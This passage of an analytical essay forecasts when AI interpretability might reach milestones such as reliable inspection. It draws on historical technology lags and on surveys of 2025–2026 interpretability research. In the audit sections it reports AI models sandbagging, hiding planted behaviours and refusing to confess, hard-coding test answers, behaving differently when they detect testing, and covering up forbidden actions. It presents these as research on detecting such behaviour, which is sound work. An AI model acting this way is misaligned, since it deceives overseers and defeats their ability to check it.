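In the cases covered so far, the median wait between deployment and a first explanation was 22 years. The median wait for reliable inspection, the milestone closest to Amodei's "MRI for AI", was 106 years, but that figure comes from only five cases. A forecaster can't apply either number directly to AI, because the cases are a biased sample and because people have already used AI models for several years without an explanation, so AI's wait is already longer than the shortest ones in the sample.

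### The lags side by side

The median is the middle value when the lags are sorted. Unlike an average, it can be calculated without knowing the exact length of a censored lag, as long as that lag clearly belongs in the upper half.

Where a case has several possible dates, the table again uses the shortest lag. A minus sign means the milestone came before deployment, and a plus sign marks a censored case. Each drug counts separately for first explanation, because each needed its own. For the other milestones, medicine counts once, starting from Withering's book of 1785, because the same trial method and the same law apply to all drugs.

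| Milestone | Lags in years, shortest first | Median |
|---|---|---|
| First explanation (18 cases) | −22 welded ships; −11 statins; −7 lift; −5 imatinib; −2 software; below 0 drag near the speed of sound; 2 flying qualities; 7 flutter; 21 penicillin; 23 chlorpromazine; 35 boilers; 53 thalidomide; 56 structural steel; 72 aspirin; 77+ lithium; 112 steam engine; 172 digitalis; 180+ ether | 22 |
| Predictive theory (11 cases) | 8 drag near the speed of sound; 10 lift; 14 welded ships; 18 software; 26 flutter; 32 flying qualities; 92 structural steel; 115+ boilers; 115+ onset of turbulence; 140 steam engine; 240+ drugs | 32 |
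| Reliable inspection (5 cases) | 27 software; 28 welded ships; 106 structural steel; 115+ boilers; 163 drugs | 106 |
| Required practice (6 cases) | 31 welded ships; 34 flying qualities; 50 boilers; 75+ software; 109 structural steel; 177 drugs | 62 to 80, depending on software |

### Why the milestones give different answers

One person can publish a first explanation, and it counts even if engineers ignore it for decades, as they did with Griffith's. A predictive theory takes longer because it has to give usable numbers for real devices, which usually takes years of measurement as well as mathematics.

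Reliable inspection needs a large set of devices with known faults, like the Air Force's cracked aircraft parts, and neither kind of theory provides one. Few organisations pay to assemble such a set until an accident forces them to. Laws also tend to follow accidents, so they can be passed before anyone has measured how well an inspection works.

The medians also differ because the rows contain different cases. For example, half of the first explanations are for drugs. Comparing two milestones within one technology avoids this problem, and the result does not depend on the deployment date. In software, 29 years passed between the first explanation and the first measured inspection (1949 to 1978). The gap was 50 years for metals (1921 to 1971) and at least 79 years for boilers (1836 to 1915).

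Medicine, by contrast, had the randomised trial from 1948, before researchers had explained any of the nine drugs. Developers might likewise learn to measure the faults of AI models without understanding them, by testing behaviour on a large scale. That would make AI safer, but it would not win Amodei's bet, which is about interpretability.

### Famous mysteries and unfinished cases

Two biases push these medians in opposite directions. The first comes from relying on famous cases, since historians seldom write about a drug whose mechanism was known when it was introduced. By Lau and Seifert's count, the mechanism was unclear for only 8 per cent of the FDA's recent approvals. If we replaced the nine drugs in the table with nine chosen at random from those approvals, about eight would have a lag of zero or less, and the median for first explanation would fall from 22 years to below zero.

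The other bias comes from leaving out unfinished cases, as LeCun's list of devices did. Without ether and lithium, the median for first explanation drops from 22 years to 14. Without boilers, turbulence and drugs, the median for predictive theory drops from 32 years to 22. Removing only the boilers cuts the median for reliable inspection from 106 years to 67.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is a standard way to include unfinished cases. Suppose mathematicians pose ten problems and solve four of them after 20 years, leaving 60 per cent open. Two of the remaining six are only 30 years old, so they count as open up to that age and are left out after it. Mathematicians solve one of the last four after 50 years, leaving three quarters of those open. The estimated share still open after 50 years is then three quarters of 60 per cent, or 45 per cent. Dropping the two younger problems from the start would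 give three out of eight, or 37.5 per cent.

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* applied this method to conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and estimated that half remained open 117 years after they were posed. The data stop in 2020, before AI models began writing proofs. Bergal lists several ways fame could distort the figure. For instance, people may remember an old conjecture mainly if somebody solved it, but they may also remember the hardest ones best.

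AI Impacts, the research group that published Bergal's figures, had a similar problem when it studied technologies. One of its researchers looked for patterns in how major advances such as the laser and penicillin came about. The public had suggested most of the examples as possible sudden leaps, and the group had favoured those with clear measures of progress. The researcher found four patterns and estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that at least one was mostly wrong.

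### Reactors, transistors and X-rays

One remedy is to look for cases in which science came before the technology. *Which came first, science or engineering?*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, proposes a list of cases where science came first and cases where engineering did, and gives the atomic bomb as an example of the former. Science also came first for the nuclear reactor.

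Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained nuclear fission in early 1939. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor, after using smaller piles of uranium and graphite to calculate how large it had to be. Routine use began in 1944 at Hanford, in Washington state, where reactors made plutonium for bombs. The explanation came five years before deployment and a predictive theory two years before. The first Hanford reactor still shut itself down within about a day of starting up, because the reaction had produced xenon, which absorbs neutrons. The physicists had not allowed for this, and the engineers could restart the reactor at full power only because they had left room for extra fuel.

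John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first transistor at Bell Labs in December 1947. In 1949 their colleague William Shockley published the theory of junctions, the boundaries inside a semiconductor that control the current. Bell Labs announced a working junction transistor in 1951, and transistor hearing aids went on sale in 1952. The theory came two years after the invention but three years before routine use.

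X-rays took longer to explain. Doctors were using them in 1896, within weeks of Wilhelm Röntgen's announcement, while physicists disagreed about whether they were waves or particles. Max von Laue and his colleagues settled the main question in 1912, after a lag of 16 years, by showing that a crystal scatters X-rays as it would waves of very short wavelength. Knowing what X-rays were did not by itself make them safe to use. Doctors had reported burns in 1896, but no international body recommended an exposure limit until 1934.

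Adding the three cases lowers the median time to a first explanation from 22 years to 16. Adding the reactor and the transistor lowers the median time to a predictive theory from 32 years to 26. But physicists could design a reactor only after somebody had explained fission, whereas companies already sell AI models that nobody can explain. Cases in which the explanation came first are therefore weak evidence of how much longer it will take to explain AI.

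### Reference class forecasting

The kitchen owner who asked her neighbours was using a method called reference class forecasting. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished what a forecaster knows about the particular case from what she knows about the outcomes of similar cases. They argued that people rely too heavily on the particular case, even when they have little evidence about it.

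They proposed a correction, which they illustrated with a publisher. An editor expects a new novel to sell 12,000 copies, but novels of its type sell 4,000 on average. If he were shown two manuscripts, he thinks he could pick the better seller 80 per cent of the time. Chance alone would give 50 per cent, so they measured his skill as 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect foresight. He should then move only 0.6 of the way from the average to his own guess:

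4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) recounts Kahneman's own experience of the problem. He was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and each member estimated how long the work would take. The estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and he thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum. In an account printed by McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman concedes that the expert's informal survey did not meet scientific standards. It was still far more accurate than the team's estimates, including the one the expert had made minutes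 earlier.

In 2003 Kahneman and Dan Lovallo presented the method to business readers, and Flyvbjerg turned it into a procedure for public works. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes and decides where the new project belongs in it. Planners had good reason to want this procedure, because railways had cost on average 44.7 per cent more than forecast and roads 20.4 per cent more, and the forecasts had not improved in 70 years. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004.

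There is fairly good evidence that reference class forecasting helps with ordinary projects. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared it with the most common traditional methods, using data from real projects, and found that it gave the best forecasts of both cost and time. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, studied a four-year forecasting tournament run for US intelligence agencies. Forecasters randomly assigned to less than an hour of training, part of it on comparison classes, were 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than the others.

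The training covered several techniques, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of comparison classes. In the experiment's last year, trained forecasters ticked a box for each principle they had used. Of the ten principles, using comparison classes had the strongest link with accuracy, though perhaps the better forecasters used them more. The questions were also unlike Amodei's bet. A typical one was whether Russia would test a missile by a certain date, and the forecasters learned the answer within months.

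People can also easily ignore a class of past cases when they have a vivid example. *The outside view*, a chapter on decision-making, describes people choosing between medical treatments. Only 39 per cent chose a treatment that worked 90 per cent of the time when they also learned of one patient's bad experience with it, but 78 per cent chose a treatment that worked 30 per cent of the time when they learned of a good one. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration is also vivid, but it does not show how long the rest of the work on interpretability will take.

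### Choosing a class to suit the answer

Kahneman and Tversky thought the method had limits. They described some forecasts as "essentially unique" because almost no past outcomes were relevant, such as the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. They suggested that a forecaster could sometimes get around this by forecasting a different quantity. The costs of new products in different industries may have nothing in common, but how far those products exceed their budgets may be quite similar. Counting years from deployment to a milestone similarly lets us compare engines, drugs and software.

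Critics make the more serious complaint that every case belongs to many classes, so people can pick whichever one gives the answer they want. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that this is a problem for every theory of probability that gives useful guidance. He thinks part of the problem disappears once we accept that a probability is always relative to some condition, but he concedes that a forecaster still has to decide which condition to use.

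A trained neural network resembles a machine in that people make it, but Amodei says developers grow it more than they build it.

| Class | Median lag to a first explanation |
|---|---|
| Machines, structures and software (9 cases) | 2 years |
| Drugs (9 cases) | 53 years |
| All 18 cases | 22 years |

With smaller samples, the average depends even more on which cases are chosen. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter in a textbook on AI safety, recommends averaging three to five past examples as a baseline. On average, the explanation came at least 122 years after deployment for digitalis, ether, lithium, aspirin and the steam engine, but about nine years before deployment for statins, imatinib, lift, software and welded ships.

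Disputes about AI often turn into what forecasters call reference class tennis, in which each side answers the other's set of comparable cases with one of its own. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a blog post, criticised people who expected human-level AI before 2030 because the tasks AI could complete were steadily getting longer. It pointed instead to interest rates, to failed predictions going back to the 1960s and to surveys of experts, most of which suggested a later date. In 2026 the blogger added "It looks like I was wrong!" to a note at the top of the post.

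Forecasters in the tournament were also free to choose their comparison classes, and those who used them still tended to do better. Judging a case on its details leaves at least as much room for wishful thinking and is harder for others to check. A forecaster can limit wishful thinking by setting the rules before collecting the dates and reporting the answer for every plausible class. If two reasonable classes give 2 years and 53, as they do here, she should be very unsure of any single figure.

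She should also be slow to adjust the result. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that adjustments can bring back the bias the method was meant to remove, and accepts them only on strong evidence that the new project differs from past ones. The method may also miss outcomes beyond all precedent, as *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) acknowledges. This weakness matters here if Amodei is right that AI's opacity is unprecedented.

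### The chance of success in the next five years

A forecast for AI also has to allow for the time that has already passed. Let T be the lag for AI, t the years since deployment and h the further years in question. F(x) is the share of lags in the reference class that are no longer than x years. The chance of reaching the milestone within the next h years, given that nobody has reached it yet, is:

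P(T ≤ t + h | T > t) = [F(t + h) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so t is 4, and setting h to 5 extends the forecast to the end of 2031. Suppose scientists explained 5 of 100 similar technologies within four years of deployment and 26 within nine. AI has gone four years without being explained, so we compare it only with the other 95. Scientists explained 21 of those in the next five years, so the chance that they will explain AI by the end of 2031 is 21/95, or 22 per cent.

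Those numbers come from a lognormal distribution with a median of 15 years and a spread of 0.8. The logarithms of the lags follow a bell curve, so a few lags are very long. A spread of 0.8 means about two thirds of the lags are within a factor of 2.2 of the median. With a median of 40 years, the same formula gives only 3 per cent.

The answer also depends on which year counts as AI's first deployment. ChatGPT brought language models to the general public in 2022, but OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3, an earlier model, since 2020. The modern use of neural networks dates from about 2012, when one won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The next table shows the results for each starting year, using the medians from the case studies and a spread of 0.8.

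| Milestone | Median lag | Chance by the end of 2031, from 2022 | From 2020 | From 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 22 years | 12% | 15% | 20% |
| Predictive theory | 32 years | 5% | 7% | 13% |
| Reliable inspection | 106 years | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Required practice | About 70 years | 0.5% | 0.9% | 3% |

Including the reactor, the transistor and X-rays raises the chance of a first explanation, counted from 2022, to 20 per cent from 12, and the chance of a predictive theory to 8 per cent from 5. Extending the forecast to the end of 2035, the last year of Amodei's bet, gives a 24 per cent chance of a first explanation with the original median, and a 0.4 per cent chance of reliable inspection.

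An earlier start raises the chances in the table because more of the expected wait is already over. Under other assumptions, an earlier start has no effect or lowers the chances. For example, Bergal's conjectures fit a curve in which the chance of a solution is about 0.6 per cent every year, however long people have already tried, so the chance over five years is about 3 per cent for new and old problems alike.

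It is also possible to ignore other technologies and use only AI's own record. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a method that treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. In its simplest version, Laplace's rule, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is 1/(n + 2). After four failures it is 1/6, and the chance of five more failures is:

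5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 × 8/9 × 9/10 = 1/2

Laplace's rule gives a 50 per cent chance of success by 2031 if the clock starts in 2022, but only 25 per cent if it starts in 2012, because the earlier start adds ten years of failure. These figures are probably far too high. The rule assumes a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year, which Open Philanthropy, the foundation that developed the fuller method to forecast human-level AI, considers implausible. The foundation therefore chooses a lower starting chance, based partly on how past technologies fared, which brings back the problem of choosing a class.

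Counting cases is the simplest check on the lognormal figures. Eleven of the 18 technologies and drugs still had no explanation four years after deployment. Scientists explained one of the 11, flutter, in the next five years. That is 9 per cent, close to the 12 per cent in the table. The count is also one in 11 for predictive theory, none in five for reliable inspection, and none in six for required practice.

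The figure of 0.1 per cent for reliable inspection is much too precise for five cases. If we count medicine from aspirin in 1899 instead of foxglove in 1785, the median falls from 106 years to 49 and the chance rises to 1.6 per cent. If the median stays at 106 years but the spread widens from 0.8 to 1.2, the chance rises to 1.7 per cent. If software and welded ships are the best guides, the median is about 28 years and the chance is 7 per cent by 2031 and 16 per cent by 2035.

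The cases are not independent either, since structural steel and welded ships share inspection tests. Even if they were independent, one success in 11 would be compatible with a true chance of success from under 1 per cent to about 41 per cent. If the true chance were 45 per cent, a set of five cases would still contain no successes about one time in 20.

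## How far interpretability has come by December 2026

Four years after ChatGPT's release, researchers can label most of the small parts of some AI models, but they cannot yet explain how those parts together produce most of a model's behaviour. They have also begun to measure how often auditors find faults deliberately planted in a model. The rates are low, and in the largest comparison the most successful tools did not look inside the model.

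### Neurons, features and superposition

A model contains units called neurons, each of which outputs a number called its activation. For years, neurons seemed to be the wrong parts to study. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation was superposition. On this view, a model needs more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons. Two neurons can hold three concepts this way:

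| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tuesday | −0.5 | −0.87 |

An activation of −0.5 in neuron 1 could mean a car or a Tuesday, but neuron 2's activation shows which. Superposition works better for concepts that rarely occur together, because their signals interfere when they do. A cat and a car together produce activations of 0.5 in neuron 1 and 0.87 in neuron 2, so the signal for "cat" is only half as strong as it would be for a cat alone.

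If models work this way, researchers have to find the patterns before they can study them. Sparse autoencoders, which found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, do this. Each is a second, simpler network that takes the list of activations at one point in the model, x, and rebuilds it approximately as a sum:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is the fixed pattern for one feature, and each f is that feature's strength. Training penalises both the error in rebuilding x and the sum of the f's, so only a few f's are nonzero for any one word. Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is strongest and name it.

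The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or wording. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9, and the model answered 95 instead of 88. The strongest features for single words concerned digits and arithmetic. When the researchers trained an autoencoder on activations averaged over a whole message, its strongest feature was for wrong answers to number puzzles. The averaged features gave fuller but less exact descriptions. Their accuracy at identifying the right text out of ten was 74 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for the ordinary features.

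### Neurons that people can read

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah had found the circuit that introduced the idea, in which a detector for cars seemed to spread into unrelated neurons for dogs. According to Cammarata, nothing later in the network uses that combination, so the network was not using the dog neurons to carry information about cars. He blames Inception's design for much of the confusion in that network. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

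Cammarata also reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, which treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation as separate "poles". About 90 per cent of the poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and he could not yet explain the other 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

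These figures measure different things. The 2023 project scored automatic descriptions of whole neurons in GPT-2, a much older model, while the audit counts the jobs of poles. Better tools, newer models and a different definition could all have contributed to the rise.

Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. For example, one neuron fires strongly on the Titanic and weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Another detected the letters "iy" early in training, then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The unexplained remainder is also large in absolute terms, because Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, and 2 to 4 per cent of those poles is roughly 65,000 to 130,000.

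Goodfire has tested whether descriptions of neurons are accurate enough to use. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model and then tried three things:

- A second AI model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the other passages were random text.
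- The researchers switched the neuron off and put a simulation based on the description in its place. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired.
- They used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The last two tests are stronger evidence than a plausible label, because the researchers used the description to change what the model did. But the simulation covers only strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

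In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, fires on a question about a password-cracking program and on one about the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" both times, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, so the combination is less arbitrary than it looks. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions, so their result does not confirm Cammarata's 90 per cent.

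Researchers may also be able to trace circuits using a model's neurons, without first training an autoencoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

### Why labelled parts are not yet an explanation

A model uses very many neurons at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token so that their average prediction error rises by no more than 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has far more neurons. A 500-token answer from the largest model therefore depends on about 143 million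 separate activations, too many for anyone to read through even if every neuron had a correct label.

Labels also leave out how the parts combine. A researcher who has correctly labelled one neuron "flattery" and another "drug doses" still cannot tell whether the model will flatter a user who has got a dose wrong, because that depends on how strongly those two neurons and thousands of others fire in that conversation. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

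testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, compares Goodfire's results with the aims that researchers set out in 2021. They wanted to explain known safety problems, find new ones and perhaps anticipate the problems of models that nobody had built yet. A neuron's label comes from texts in which researchers have watched it fire, but a model may misbehave in situations unlike any of those texts.

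To match the standard set for the steam engine, an explanation of a language model must show why the model gives one answer rather than another, and where that process can go wrong. Researchers can do this for chosen examples, such as the circuit a model uses to answer "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, but not for a model's behaviour in general.

If later researchers build on Cammarata's view of neurons, they may still date the first explanation of AI models to 2026, just as the explanation of lift dates from Kutta's work rather than from its acceptance in Britain.

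### Calculating behaviour before training

Developers can predict a language model's average prediction error before they train it. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that this error falls smoothly as developers use more computation, C, for training. In their data the error was proportional to C^−0.05, so ten times as much computation reduced it by 11 per cent. Like the Wrights' wind tunnel tables, the formula summarises measurements without explaining them. Developers also cannot tell from the average error whether a model will flatter or deceive its users.

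Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which appeared on 3 December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, deals with such traits. It proposes a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and reports tests on several training set-ups. The framework may grow into a predictive theory. So far it helps researchers explain why a trait spread during training, which is easier than predicting which traits a finished model will have.

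### Audits of models with planted faults

The test that Amodei described in his essay took place in early 2025. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the fault was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of them found it. Those three could examine the model's internals and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only converse with the model.

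The comparison cannot separate the value of interpretability from the value of the training data, which contained documents describing the flaws. It also involved only one fault in one model. Even if the four attempts had been independent, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 25 per cent.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar game with ten models, some of which were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. Sandbagging could make a dangerous model look harmless. The researchers could not estimate a detection rate because they had only one team of auditors, and a team that has learned the answers cannot take a blind test again. They warned that a method that works once people know which models are sandbagging might not have worked before.

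Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by using an AI agent as the auditor, since it can start afresh each time. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained them not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

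| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Looks inside the model? | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text outside the chat format | No | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| The model continues an answer that the auditor has begun | No | 51.6% |
| The auditor alters activations to push the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

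For the three most successful tools, a helper model wrote a wide range of prompts. Without that help, the same tools did no better than ordinary conversation.

Whether interpretability tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess.

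Sometimes the agent had useful evidence and failed to use it. One model cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The autoencoder did help in another case, where the agent found a model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 by conversation alone. Having the model continue raw text worked better, in 15 of 16 runs. Pushing a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it did not have, and the agent then wasted time on them.

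These rates may understate what interpretability can do, because a more capable agent might have used the same evidence better. They may also overstate it, because planted behaviours can leave unusually clear traces and ten guesses is a generous allowance. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the rates do not measure how often the agent would have wrongly reported one in a model that had none.

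By March 2025, sparse autoencoders had disappointed researchers at Google DeepMind. The team compared them with probes, simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations, for detecting harmful requests. The probes did better, especially on kinds of requests missing from the training examples, and the team cut back its work on autoencoders. Probes also use the model's internals, so this result counts against sparse autoencoders but not against interpretability as a whole.

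Neurons have done somewhat better in more recent tests. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in a model before and after training that planted a hidden fault in the model's behaviour. The comparison helped an auditor find the fault, but it requires an earlier version of the model without the fault. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than trained classifiers.

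The test models can distort the scores. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 small models that another group had trained to follow a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. The training had damaged them. Compared with the original model, they scored 85.7 per cent on a conversation test and 46.7 per cent on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked.

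Wang and colleagues retrained the models from scratch, with the same hidden rules but a different method. They tested the logit lens on them, a tool that shows which words a model ranks highest partway through its calculation. The lens's ability to recover the hidden rule improved most in the models whose general abilities had improved most. A damaged test model can therefore make a tool look worse than it is, while some ways of planting a behaviour can make a tool look better than it is by leaving obvious traces in the activations.

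### What the 2027 goal would require

Anthropic's goal for 2027 was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems". If "reliably" means what it meant to the US Air Force, a tool would need a detection rate of at least 90 per cent, shown with 95 per cent confidence. To meet that standard for one kind of fault, it would have to find the fault in each of 29 separately trained models that had it.

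The test has to cover each kind of fault separately, because detection rates vary widely. Using conversation alone, the agent in AuditBench found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found deference to mistaken users in only 17. With 29 models for each of 14 kinds of fault, the full test would need 406 models. AuditBench has four for each kind. If a tool found the fault in all four, we could be 95 per cent confident only that its true detection rate for that kind was above 47 per cent.

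"Most" would then mean passing the test for at least 8 of the 14 kinds. Even a tool with a true detection rate of 98 per cent would pass for only about eight on average, because it would fail each test nearly half the time, as a crack inspector with the same detection rate would. No published audit comes near this standard. On the easiest group of models in AuditBench, the best tool, which was not an interpretability tool, succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs.

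A harder problem is that researchers have no agreed list of "model problems". An aircraft inspector knows what a crack is before looking for one, but scepticism about AI regulation is a fault in a model only if its developers did not intend it or its users do not know about it. Researchers also tend to plant faults they have already thought of. The real misbehaviour that Lindsey reports includes cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, neither of which is among AuditBench's 14 behaviours.

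Anthropic has written more precise goals than its interpretability goal, which has a deadline but no comparison to measure success against. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a promise from February 2026 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. By 1 January 2027, the method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's public bug bounty combined. Anthropic said it had moderate confidence of success, compared its system with bounties that ran from April to September, and recorded the goal as complete on 6 October.

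### Full understanding or present problems

In May 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability would not become a highly reliable way to find deception in very advanced AI. He had once believed that it would, because a model can presumably fake its answers more easily than its internal processes. He came to think that interpretability has faults as serious as those of testing a model from outside. The tools miss things, so researchers may find evidence of deception but cannot show that there is none. Researchers also have no record of what is happening inside a model to check the tools against. He still wanted interpretability as one safeguard among several.

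One reader replied that people who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only the part they understood. Another answered that no explanation had yet accounted for more than 20 to 50 per cent of even the small parts of a model that it covered.

In December 2025 DeepMind's team adopted a similar view as its policy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that they had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working directly on safety problems. They measure progress on tasks with a checkable result. They also advise researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and to design new ones only when those fail.

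In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave an example from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In safety tests, the model's responses often included remarks that it was probably being tested, so its good behaviour might have been limited to tests. Anthropic's researchers found activation patterns connected with recognising a test and suppressed them, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. They learned something useful about the tests without explaining the whole model.

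Cammarata draws the opposite lesson from the neurons he studied, and thinks the outlook for understanding whole networks may be far better than he had feared. He and Nanda could both be right, because Cammarata claims that people can understand the parts of a network, while Nanda doubts that any search could rule out deception. A developer might understand 97 per cent of a model's neurons and still not know whether the other 3 per cent matter.

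Lindsey's reasons for the similar shift at Anthropic are more about urgency than any failure of the old programme. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, the outside methods that performed best in AuditBench may become less effective, and developers will need to examine the models' internals.

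Anthropic has newer tools for this. It describes training Claude to translate its own internal states into ordinary language, though people then have to check that the translation is right. Another tool, the J-lens, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through a calculation. In the Dallas example, it should ideally show "Texas" before the model outputs "Austin". The October 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reports an improved version that finds such intermediate steps more reliably.

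Anthropic mostly uses interpretability after something has gone wrong. Its researchers find a worrying conversation, look for the features or concepts active in it, and then watch for them elsewhere. They used groups of features this way for the safety report on Claude Opus 4.6. Crash investigators work similarly, starting from a known failure and looking for its cause. Amodei's "MRI" is closer to routine inspection, in which nobody knows beforehand whether there is a fault.

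### Dates for AI models

By a loose standard, AI has reached the inspection milestone unusually fast. AuditBench measured success rates at finding planted faults about three years after ChatGPT's release, while software took 27 years to reach that point and welded ships took 28. But AuditBench's rates are low, and the highest came from tools that do not look inside the model. Amodei's bet depends on high rates from tools that do, so the table scores the two kinds of tool separately. Lags are counted from 2022.

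The European Union's AI Act is the closest thing to a rule requiring interpretability. It obliges makers of the most capable models to evaluate them and test them against attacks, but they can do both without studying the models' internals.

| Milestone | Position in December 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| First explanation | Labels for most neurons in some open models; circuits for chosen examples | At least 4 years (censored) |
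| Predictive theory | Formulas for average error, but not for particular behaviours | At least 4 years (censored) |
| Inspection with a measured success rate, planted faults | Reached in February 2026 (AuditBench) | About 3 years |
| Reliable inspection by interpretability | No high detection rate for any agreed list of faults | At least 4 years (censored) |
| Required practice | Duties to test models, but not to inspect their internals | At least 4 years (censored) |

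## Adjusting the base rate for how AI differs

The base rate is for an average technology, but AI differs from engines, wings and drugs. An explanation could come sooner because researchers can read every number inside a model and AI systems can do part of the research, or later because models change every few months and there may be no short explanation of how one works. Allowing for these differences raises the chance of a first explanation by the end of 2035 from 24 per cent to about 49 per cent. The chance of reliable inspection by then rises from under 1 per cent to about 16 per cent, although plausible assumptions give anything from 2 to 50 per cent.

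### Complete access to the parts

AI developers can observe the systems they study far more closely than engineers or doctors could. Nineteenth-century engineers could not see inside a working boiler, and doctors still cannot watch most drugs act inside a patient. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) points out that developers know a network's design, data, goal and learning rule exactly, and can record every weight and activation. Experiments are also easier to repeat. A researcher can put the same question to the same model a thousand times and switch off a different neuron each time, whereas a patient's first dose of a drug can change how they respond to the next.

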